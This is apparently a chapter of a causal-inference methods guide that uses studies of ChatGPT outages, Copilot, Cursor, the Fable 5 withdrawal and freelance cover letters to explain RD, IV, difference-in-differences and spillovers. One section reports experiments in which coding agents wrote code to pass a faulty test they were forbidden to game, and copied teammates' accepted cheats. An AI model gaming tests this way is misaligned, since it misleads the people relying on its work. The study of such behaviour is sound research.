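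*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines trading by retail investors (private individuals rather than institutions) during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each share's trading during an outage with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, retail volume was 5.6% lower and the number of retail trades 6.3% lower.

Matching by time of day removes lasting differences between shares and the usual pattern of trading within a day, but not whatever was unusual about that Thursday. Every share is treated at once, so none can serve as a comparison. Major news might send so many people to ChatGPT that it crashes. Such news would also increase trading, so it would probably hide part of the decline. The result holds when Xiaoxue He leaves out days with company news, inflation figures or interest rate announcements, and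 a placebo test found no significant effect.

The two studies reach different conclusions. Cheng and colleagues find that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT leads retail investors to make the same mistakes at the same time, because during ChatGPT outages their opinions diverge more and the market-wide part of volatility is 27.5% lower.

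Neither study can show how ChatGPT has affected trading since 2022, because an outage suddenly takes a tool away from people who have arranged their work around it. Some of them will wait, so part of the missing trade may take place later that afternoon. Measuring the long-run effect would require a comparison with investors who never had ChatGPT, and who might have paid for a research service or become better at reading company accounts. Similarly, a power cut shows how much a factory depends on electricity today, but a factory that had never had electricity would have been built around steam engines. People can therefore depend heavily on a system in the short run even if it has brought them little long-run benefit. The Italian ban gave people four weeks to adapt, which is longer than any outage but still too short for firms to retrain staff or change whom they hire.

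### Eligibility thresholds and regression discontinuity

Eligibility rules can provide a comparison that lasts for years. Suppose a company gives a coding tool free to anyone who maintains a software project with a popularity score of at least 1,000. Maintainers of popular projects differ from others in many ways, but those who score 1,005 are probably much like those who score 995. A regression discontinuity design compares people on either side of such a cut-off:

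1. Plot the outcome, such as the share of a maintainer's work that is coding, against the score.
2. Fit one line to people a little below the cut-off and another to people a little above it.
3. Measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If one line reaches 40% there and the other 45%, the effect of eligibility is 5 percentage points.
4. Divide by the jump in use to get the effect of using the tool. If use jumps from 20% to 70%, this effect is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

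The lines are needed because the outcome may change with popularity anyway. The design fails if people can control precisely which side of the cut-off they end up on, for instance by asking friends for the last few votes. Researchers therefore check whether suspiciously many people score just above the cut-off. The design also fails if some other benefit starts at the same score.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, applied this design to GitHub's programme of free Copilot access, using millions of recorded activities over two years. Maintainers with access shifted their work towards coding and away from managing their projects. Two of the five researchers work for GitHub and its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot but are also well placed to run such a study because they know the cut-off. The estimate applies to maintainers near that cut-off.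 Beginners, who have no project to manage, and maintainers of world-famous projects may respond quite differently.

Rules that exclude some people from a system can look like thresholds but be less useful for comparison. The age check that OpenAI added for Italy kept out children under 13. Comparing the wellbeing of children just under and just over 13 would not isolate ChatGPT's effect, because many social media services also admit people at 13. Exclusions by country are usually worse. ChatGPT has been unavailable in China, Iran and Russia, but few people would expect these countries' labour markets to move in parallel with Germany's. Bard reached the EU later than Britain and the United States, which allows a fairer comparison, but Europeans already had ChatGPT by then, so the comparison could measure only the effect of adding a second chatbot.

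### The June 2026 withdrawal and instrumental variables

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fable 5 is the more useful case because Mythos 5 had gone only to a few partners working on cyber defence.

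As in Italy, users did not control when the suspension happened, but it was worldwide, so no other country can serve as the comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) instead compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that were merged into a project within seven days. This merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

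That is an effect of access. To estimate the effect of use, Hua treats access as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use a system but has no other connection to the outcome. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the instrument changes use. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the group's pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 27% afterwards, so on average access raised use by 54 percentage points.
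2. Estimate how much the instrument changes the outcome, here 1.4 points.
3. Divide the second figure by the first. With unrounded figures this gives 2.7 points per pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

This is the same division as in the hospital experiment, but without random assignment, researchers have to argue that the instrument is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. Dividing also magnifies any error, especially when the instrument changes use only a little. Hua's estimate of the effect of use is +0.8 points based on the three days in June alone. It is +8.5 points, with an interval from −6.3 to +23.4, based on July alone, when access raised use by only 26 points. Anything else that raised the merge rate by one point in July would add nearly four points to that estimate.

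Several other changes in July could have affected the two groups of developers differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the model came back with a new safety filter, which flagged more harmless coding requests and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and access through other companies' cloud platforms took longer to return. The July treatment was therefore a more restricted product than the June one. Anthropic also released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The 4 July holiday matters less, because it presumably affected both groups alike.

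The comparison also has weaknesses. Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, which happens in about 1% of merged pull requests made with Anthropic's coding tool. Relative to the comparison group, the treated developers' merge rate was also 2.6 points lower before Fable 5 existed than during the suspension. They had no access in either period, so this gap should be zero. It is not statistically significant but is larger than the estimated effect of access.

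Hua's title claims more than these data can support. More than nine in ten pull requests were already merged before the release, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had merged 95% of their own pull requests. A better model might have saved them hours without changing whether they accepted the result. The results from the withdrawal do make a large jump in the merge rate unlikely. But the withdrawal came only three days after the release, so even a perfect comparison would measure only the effect of losing a model that people had barely begun to use.

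## Estimating effects when access arrives at different times

Many AI systems reach people at different times, whereas Fable 5 disappeared for every user on the same day. Employers buy coding tools in different quarters, call centres train their staff in batches, and news publishers block AI companies' crawlers in different months. When a rollout is staggered like this, researchers can estimate how people with a system would have fared without it by looking at people who are still waiting for it.

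Each adoption date provides a separate test of the tool's effect. Anything else that changed in Italy in April 2023 could be mistaken for an effect of the ChatGPT ban. But if forty firms adopt a tool in twenty different months, some other event would have to coincide with most of those dates to cause the same mistake. Firms that adopt later are also often a better comparison than firms that never adopt, because they wanted the tool too. However, the dates are not random. If firms tend to buy the tool just before a busy year, all of these tests will be biased in the same way.

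### How the usual regression can miss a gain

For a long time, most researchers analysed staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × D(i,t) + error

Y(i,t) is the outcome of firm i in period t. The constant a(i) absorbs lasting differences between firms, and b(t) absorbs shocks that hit all firms in the same period. D(i,t) is 1 if firm i has the tool in period t and 0 otherwise, so β is meant to be the effect of the tool. With two groups and two periods, β is the same difference-in-differences as in the example of complaints in two regions. With more adoption dates, β can be a very inaccurate estimate of the tool's effect.

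Suppose firm A gets a tool in period 2 and firm B gets it in period 3. Without the tool, each would produce 10 units per period. The tool adds 2 units to A's output in period 2 and 6 units in period 3, once the staff have learned to use it. It adds 2 units to B's output in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 12 (effect +2) | 16 (effect +6) |
| Firm B | 10 | 10 | 12 (effect +2) |

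The regression combines two comparisons:

- Between periods 1 and 2, A gets the tool while B has none. A's output rises by 2 and B's by 0, which gives an estimate of +2.
- Between periods 2 and 3, B gets the tool while A already has it. B's output rises by 2 and A's by 4, which gives an estimate of −2.

The regression averages them, so β is 0, although the true effects are 2, 6 and 2. The error comes from comparing B with A after A has the tool. A gained 4 units in period 3 because its staff got better at using the tool, but the calculation subtracts those 4 units from B's gain as if B would have gained them even without the tool.

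In terms of the true effects, β is A's effect in period 2, minus half of A's effect in period 3, plus half of B's effect in period 3, or 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The largest effect, A's in period 3, has a negative weight. If it had grown to 10 instead of 6, β would be −2, so a more useful tool would look harmful. If A's effect had stayed at 2, β would be 2, which is correct. The regression therefore fails when effects change after adoption, and with AI they probably will, because users learn and models improve. It could also miss a harm that builds up with use.

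In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that β is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. His decomposition lists each comparison's estimate and its weight, which depends on the groups' sizes and when they adopt. Econometricians call a comparison with a firm that already has the tool a forbidden comparison, and here one has half the weight. If forbidden comparisons have little weight, the regression may be good enough.

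The decomposition shows the problem but doesn't fix it. Adding firms that never adopt the tool helps, but not always enough. If we add a firm C that never gets the tool and always produces 10 units, β rises to 2. The sign is now right, but the estimate is still below 3.3, the average of the three true effects, because A's effect of 6 gets a weight of zero.

### Estimators that use only untreated comparisons

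Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, begin by defining the effect they want instead of accepting whatever average the regression produces. They put all units first treated in the same period, g, into one group. The group-time effect ATT(g,t) is the average effect on that group in period t:

ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | group g]

If parallel trends holds, it equals a difference-in-differences that starts in period g − 1, the last period before the group got the tool:

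ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | group g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | comparison group]

The comparison group consists of units that never get the tool, or of all units that do not yet have it in period t. With firm C in the data, this recovers every effect:

- ATT(2,2): A's output has risen by 2 since period 1, and the output of B and C by 0, so the effect is 2.
- ATT(2,3): A's output has risen by 6 since period 1, and C's by 0, so the effect is 6.
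- ATT(3,3): B's output has risen by 2 since period 2, and C's by 0, so the effect is 2.

Without firm C, the method recovers only the first of these, because no firm is untreated in period 3.

Researchers usually want to summarize these effects in fewer numbers. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) describes two common ways to average them. An overall effect averages each group's effects over time and then weights the groups by size, which here gives (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3. An event study averages by time since adoption, which gives 2 in the first period with the tool and 6 in the next, when the only data are from firm A. In real data, the later estimates in an event study also often come only from early adopters, who may be unusually keen.

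Two other methods follow the same principle. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess proposed an imputation estimator, which fits the firm and period constants to untreated observations only. It uses them to predict what each treated firm would have produced without the tool, then averages the differences between actual and predicted output. In a stacked design, researchers build a separate dataset around each adoption date, keep only the units treated on that date and units that stay untreated throughout the window, and then analyse all the datasets together.

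| Method | Comparison units |
|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | Never treated, not yet treated and already treated |
| Goodman-Bacon decomposition | The same, but with the weight of each comparison shown |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | Never treated, or not yet treated |
| Imputation | Never treated and not yet treated |
| Stacked design | Untreated throughout the window around each date |

An event study can use any of these comparisons. If researchers add a term for each period before and after adoption to the usual regression, already-treated units still serve as comparisons and can distort even the estimates for periods before adoption.

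A better estimator can still give unreliable results if the comparison is poor. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to American minimum wage increases between 2001 and 2007 and found a fall in teenage employment, whereas a two-way regression had found no harm. But they also found evidence against parallel trends, so they advised readers to interpret the result with care.

### A rollout that depended on training slots

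In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents got access only after a three-hour training session, and just two people ran these sessions, alongside their other work. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting customer service. In the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021.

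Access to the assistant raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by 15%. Managers had some choice over who got it first. Before the rollout, the agents they chose were already solving 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got the assistant. The estimate would have been 24% without adjustments for differences between agents and in their experience.

The 15% estimate comes from the usual regression, but four newer estimators gave similar results. This makes sense because the effect changed little after the second month, and only 1,636 agents ever got access, which left plenty of untreated agents for comparison.

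Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster and slightly worse. In the experiment at Alibaba, the best agents also received lower ratings, but the average gain in speed was much smaller than in the American rollout, where chats became 8.5% shorter. Ni and colleagues also found that agents with the assistant replied faster later in the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions, which timing only the assisted part would have missed.

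### Cursor: fast at first, and perhaps more complex

The choice of estimator matters much more for the study of Cursor in open-source projects. He et al. dated each project's adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, between January 2024 and March 2025. In the first month, lines of code added rose three- to fivefold and commits rose 55%. By the third month, neither was significantly higher than it would have been without Cursor. Their main results use imputation, but they also published estimates from two other methods. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

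| Outcome | Two-way fixed effects | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +18%* | +3% | −1% |
| Lines added | +83%* | +29%* | +54%* |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18%* | +30%* | −10% |
| Code complexity | +26%* | +42%* | −4% |

All three methods show that projects added more code, but their estimates of the effect on quality differ. He et al. suggest that the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimates are noisy because many adoption groups contain fewer than 100 projects. Noise alone is a poor explanation for the difference in the complexity estimates, because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The interval runs from about −23% to +20% with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and from about +27% to +57% with imputation.

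*Speed at the Cost of Quality* also points out that the imputation estimates adjust for each project's current characteristics, including its size, while the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimates adjust only for characteristics before adoption. But if Cursor makes projects larger, adjusting for their current size should reduce its estimated effect on complexity, not increase it. The early burst of code is therefore well supported, but the lasting rise in complexity is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

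The reason the burst faded is also unclear. A settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, and He and colleagues suspect that many developers stopped using it. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing the file, which fits this explanation. However, developers are also more likely to edit any file in a busy month.

### When untreated developers run out

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which met the target.

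The order applied to everyone on the same day, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of whatever else changed at the company that summer. But developers started using AI at different times, and the researchers could date each developer's first use from usage logs. Their main sample contains 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the logs, never did.

| Method | Effect of adoption on monthly pull requests |
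|---|---|
| Developer constants and one term for the period after the order | +42% |
| Developer constants and month constants | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +18%, not significant |
| Imputation | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The 42% estimate is too high if anything besides AI sped up the whole company, because this model has no separate constant for each month. The two lowest estimates compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. He, Agarwal and colleagues argue that these are too low for an effect that grows with use, because they count the steep rise in everyone's output in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

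The small comparison group is a more convincing reason for doubt than growth in the effect, which should not be a problem in itself because both methods let the effect differ from month to month. Of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, and AI reviewers were checking everyone's code by then. The estimates are too low if AI also raised the comparison group's output, but they may be about right if something else raised everyone's output.

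The researchers' preferred figure is a gain of 46% at the level of AI use reached in April 2026. Most of it comes from an association between output and the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so this association is weaker evidence than the timing of adoption. The estimates that rely on timing and control for each month range from 14% to 22%.

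This problem will get worse as AI use becomes universal. After the last model release in the study, in February 2026, only 36 developers had at least one month without recorded AI use. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that once every unit is treated, the imputation method can no longer estimate the period constants. Researchers then have to stop at the last date with enough untreated people, so their estimates describe older models. Even before that date, the people who still avoid AI may be too unusual to serve as a comparison for everyone else.

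### More code, but not clearly more software

A company can produce more pull requests without finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined this with records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted late or not at all. Before buying such a tool, a firm usually runs a trial and gets security and legal approval. Chen and Stratton argue that the length of this process varies for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth. This is plausible, although firms that approve software quickly may also make other changes quickly.

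| Outcome | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30%* |
| Commits | +9%* | +20%* |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23%* |
| Completed tasks and projects | no significant change | no significant change |

Assistants suggest code as a programmer works, while agents can complete longer tasks with little supervision. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in firms' output. A modest increase is possible, but it would be much smaller than the increase in code.

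Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on the firms' employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff after adoption, though the estimate does not cover jobs across the economy.

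The company that ordered its engineers to double their output dealt with the bottleneck by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. These are company-wide changes over time, so they are not estimates of a causal effect. The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

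### When the tool changes after adoption

A firm that adopted an AI tool in January 2025 was probably using a much better model by December. If its gains grew over the year, an event study cannot separate the effect of staff learning from the effect of a better tool. Group-time effects can help to do so. In period 3 of the example, firms A and B have the same version of the tool, but A has used it for longer. The effect is 6 for A and 2 for B, which suggests that experience matters, unless A just benefits more from the tool. Both firms gained 2 in the period they adopted it, period 2 for A and period 3 for B, so there is no sign that the tool improved between those periods.

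He and colleagues similarly compared projects that adopted Cursor before it gained an AI agent in November 2024 with projects that adopted it afterward, and found broadly the same pattern in both. But this is only weak evidence about the agent, because the early adopters could use it as soon as it came out.

In the study of the software company, three new models came out after most developers had adopted AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI users' output rose more than non-users' output after each release, and found no significant difference. So few non-users were left that they could easily have missed a real difference. They also ran the test with a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and got an estimate about half as large as the largest one from the three actual releases.

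People also stop using AI tools, but Callaway and Sant'Anna's method assumes that a treated unit stays treated. In the Cursor study, He and colleagues counted a project as treated from adoption onward, so their estimates include projects that may have abandoned the tool. The regressions in the company study count a month without recorded use as untreated. Those estimates are closer to an effect of current use, but a developer who takes a month off after a year of using AI may not work like one who has never used it.

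### When people act before their access date

All these methods start from a period that the treatment has not yet affected. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) assumes that the treatment has no effect before it begins. This assumption can fail with AI because people often know that a tool is coming. If firm A had postponed one unit of work from period 1 to period 2 because it expected the tool, it would have produced 9 units and then 13, and the estimated effect would be 4 instead of 2.

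People may also start using a tool before the recorded date. A developer can try Cursor for weeks before adding a settings file to a project, so He and colleagues allowed for effects in the month before adoption. At the software company, 87 of the 451 adopters had submitted a pull request labelled as AI-written before their first recorded use. Starting the comparison a month or two earlier reduces this problem, but the estimate then depends on the groups following parallel trends for longer.

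A difference before the official date can also be hard to interpret. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) used a stacked design to study how AI model releases affected the electricity grid. It compared fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of data centres linked to AI companies with generators elsewhere. Two months after a release, the nearby generators produced 5.2 megawatt-hours more per hour than the comparison would predict, but they were already producing 6.3 more two months before it.

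Golden and colleagues attribute the earlier increase to training, which uses a lot of electricity before a model is released. This is reasonable, but electricity demand may also have been growing faster near those data centres for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern. In addition, the outcome they measure is local fossil generation, which can rise without an equal rise in total electricity demand. Knowing when and where each model was trained would help tell the two explanations apart, but Golden and colleagues could verify this for only four models.

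## Accounting for effects on people who did not use the system

At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, AI reviewers were soon checking the code of developers who had never used AI themselves. Most of the comparisons described so far assume that such things don't matter. Under the no-interference assumption, a person's outcome depends on whether that person gets the system, and not on who else gets it. (Statisticians treat this as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.) If it fails, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the system, because the system has changed the comparison group too. Such an effect on untreated people is a spillover, and AI can cause one in three ways:

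- **Competition:** One person's gain is another's loss. A freelancer who wins a job with an AI-written proposal takes it from a rival, and an AI search engine that answers a question may cost a website a visit. The comparison then overstates the users' gain.
- **Contamination:** AI output reaches the comparison group, for example when a programmer who doesn't use AI copies a colleague's AI-written code. If the output has the same effect on both, the comparison understates it.
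- **Market-wide change:** Prices, hiring practices or norms change for everyone. If this affects both groups equally, it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is.

### Twenty jobs for 100 applicants

Suppose 100 applicants seek 20 jobs, and employers will fill exactly 20 whatever happens. Half of the applicants then get an AI tool that improves their applications.

| | Hired without the tool | Hired once half have it | Change |
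|---|---|---|---|
| 50 applicants who get the tool | 10 (20%) | 13 (26%) | +6 points |
| 50 applicants who do not | 10 (20%) | 7 (14%) | −6 points |
| All 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 0 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 6 − (−6) = 12 points. But the users gained only 6 points compared with a world without the tool. The other 6 points are their rivals' loss, and total hiring has not changed. Assigning the tool at random would not help, because the groups would be alike at the start but would still compete afterwards.

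Each figure is useful for a different decision. An applicant whose rivals already have the tool should look at the 12-point effect, since their chance of a job is 26% with the tool and 14% without it. For a government considering whether to pay for everyone to have the tool, the relevant effect is zero, because adding 12 points to everyone's chances would predict 32 hires for 20 jobs.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

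AI-written cover letters are a real example of this problem. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and the average job attracts about 51 bids. On 19 April 2023, the platform launched, without notice, a tool that writes a cover letter for a specific job in one click. Only workers on certain paid membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The researchers estimated the effect of access by comparing 3,853 workers who had it with 14,395 who did not.

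Access to the tool made letters better tailored to the job, raising a measure of shared keywords by 0.16 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5% of the 7.4% base rate. The estimated gain for an application that used the tool is 3.2 percentage points. The tailoring result is solid, but the callback result does not hold under plausible departures from parallel trends, and Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

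OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the platform released its tool, which complicates the comparison between workers with and without access to the tool. Those with access were much more active on the platform, sending 19 applications in an average active week compared with 2 for the others, so they may also have been more willing to pay for GPT-4. Cui and colleagues allow for a change in the gap between the groups due to GPT-4, but assume that this change was complete within a month. In effect, they compare the gap after 19 April with the gap in the weeks between the two releases. Without this adjustment, the estimated effect on callbacks would be 0.78 points instead of 0.38. If GPT-4 was still spreading faster among the more active workers after April, even 0.38 is too high.

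The tool also affected workers who did not use it. Before the launch, workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, this link was 52% weaker. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who tailored their letters by hand benefited less from doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

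These figures compare periods before and after the tool's launch, because there was no version of Freelancer.com without the tool to use as a comparison. Some of the letters written without the platform's tool probably came from ChatGPT, so the 36% is not purely a spillover. However, the timing suggests that the tool played a part, because a month-by-month analysis that accounts for GPT-4 separately found that the link weakened in the first month after the tool's launch and stayed weaker.

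Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their setting violates the no-interference assumption, and they split their callback estimate into two parts:

estimate = effect of a worker's own access in the changed market + (effect of the market's change on workers with access − its effect on workers without access)

They argue that the term in brackets is probably small, because the two groups wrote similarly tailored letters and got callbacks at similar rates before the launch. But workers with access had much better reputations (an average score of 0.77, against 0.59 for the others), and employers began to give reputation more weight. Multiplying the gap in scores by the increase in that weight gives about 0.2 percentage points, more than half of the estimated gain in callbacks. This calculation is rough, and the tool may explain part of the apparent shift towards reputation, since winning callbacks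 for its users, who had better reputations, would make reputation seem to matter more. Still, the shift is another reason to doubt the callback result.

The study cannot measure how many callbacks workers without access lost, because they are the comparison group. Employers gave their letters less weight, and these workers had weaker reputations to rely on. The share of jobs that employers filled did not visibly change. So if the tool helped its users get jobs, most of those jobs would probably have gone to other workers otherwise, as in the example of the 20 jobs.

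### Designs that measure spillovers

Researchers with many separate markets can avoid some of these problems by randomising whole markets, so that everyone in a town gets the tool or nobody does. In the hiring example, employers would fill 20 jobs whether or not a town had the tool, and the estimated effect on hiring would correctly be zero. This design makes the estimate less precise because people in the same town share local shocks. With 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the variance of the estimate is about 1 + 99 × 0.05 ≈ 6 times what it would be if their outcomes were unrelated. Ten thousand people then provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Spillovers between towns can still bias the result.

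Varying the treated share between markets also shows who gains and who loses. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French programme that offered intensive job-search help to graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible job seekers who would get an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly selected the individuals within each area. The table shows percentage-point differences in employment after eight months among people who had no job at the start.

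| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of over six months | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, against areas without the programme | −1.3 (not significant) | −2.1 (significant at the 10% level) |
| Offered help, against areas without the programme | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |

An ordinary experiment within each area would have produced only the first row and made the programme look like a success. The loss to people without an offer reached 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations.

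Even with 235 areas, Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether the losses grew as the treated share rose. Eligible graduates were only 19% of young job seekers in the average area, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 percentage points. The experiment also had no data on ineligible job seekers, who may have lost jobs too. A platform that can vary access for nearly everyone competing for a job could run a much stronger test. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) explains that designs that vary the treated share across groups generally lie between randomising individuals, which is usually more precise, and randomising whole groups, which is usually less biased.

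When spillovers run through networks rather than through separate markets, researchers can use an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people into a few categories based on who received the treatment. An office worker might have the tool, lack it but have a colleague with it, or have neither. Researchers estimate the spillover by comparing the last two groups, but they have to weight people by their probability of exposure because workers with more colleagues are more likely to be exposed. If each colleague has a 10% chance of getting the tool, a worker with two colleagues has a 19% chance of exposure and a worker with 20 has an 88% chance. The estimate also depends on whether the rule captures how effects spread. A rule based on colleagues would miss AI-written text that reaches people through a shared document.

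Dividing people into more categories also leaves fewer in each. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) simulated a network in which spillovers reach people within a fixed distance, and tried 40,000 combinations of treatment probabilities. Only a limited range gave a good chance of detecting the spillover, because the test needs a balance between exposed and unexposed people among the untreated. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) gains precision by choosing the assignment and the estimator together. Its method also works where spillovers spread geographically instead of staying within groups.

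A simpler method is to create a buffer zone by leaving out untreated places that are close to treated ones. Golden and colleagues compared generators within 20 miles of data centres with generators elsewhere, but a generator 30 miles away may also be supplying the data centre. Leaving out generators between 20 and, say, 100 miles away would reduce this problem. However, if the groups start out equal in size, dropping half of the comparison group widens the confidence interval by about 22%, and the distant places that remain may be less similar to the treated ones. Buffers are also of little use online, because a freelancer's competitors can be anywhere.

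### When AI agents affect one another

AI agents that share work can also contaminate one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and predictions were fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

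When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. With a single accepted cheat planted in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

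Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous code and no work was labelled. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the test. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

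This last comparison is an exposure mapping, but neighbours' cheating may not explain the whole 42-point gap. Vaid fixed the behaviour of the planted agents only, and cheating neighbours became more common in later rounds, when cheating was rising generally. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Randomising whole groups also reduces statistical power. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, but with so few networks Vaid had little power to detect a difference.

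Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show that agents can affect one another, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. This possibility still matters when measuring a new model's effects. If a company moves half of its agents to the new model but all of them share a code repository, the other half will read the new model's code. Comparing teams with separate repositories would be safer.

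### From relative effects to an economy-wide total

Many studies of AI and jobs compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones. Suppose such a study finds that employment in the highly exposed occupations fell by 4 percentage points relative to the others. Total employment could still have risen, fallen or stayed the same, because the study measures only the difference between the two groups.

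| Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Relative effect | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | 0% | −4 points | −2% |
| −2% | +2% | −4 points | 0% |
| 0% | +4% | −4 points | +2% |
| −6% | −2% | −4 points | −4% |

In the second row, people who lose their jobs find work in other occupations. In the third, AI makes customers richer, and they spend more on services it cannot provide. In the fourth, people who lose their jobs spend less, so other people lose their jobs too. Multiplying the 4% by the number of exposed workers and calling the result "jobs lost to AI" assumes the first row. A larger sample would measure the 4 points more precisely but would not show which row is true.

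Extra data can narrow the range. Records that follow workers between jobs show whether those who leave exposed occupations find work elsewhere. Comparing local labour markets with different overall exposure can reveal spillovers within each area, but not those that reach every area through national prices or trade. To estimate the remaining effects, researchers need a model of how employers, workers and customers respond to one another. It has to specify, for instance, how many customers a firm gains when AI lowers its prices, and how easily workers can change occupation.

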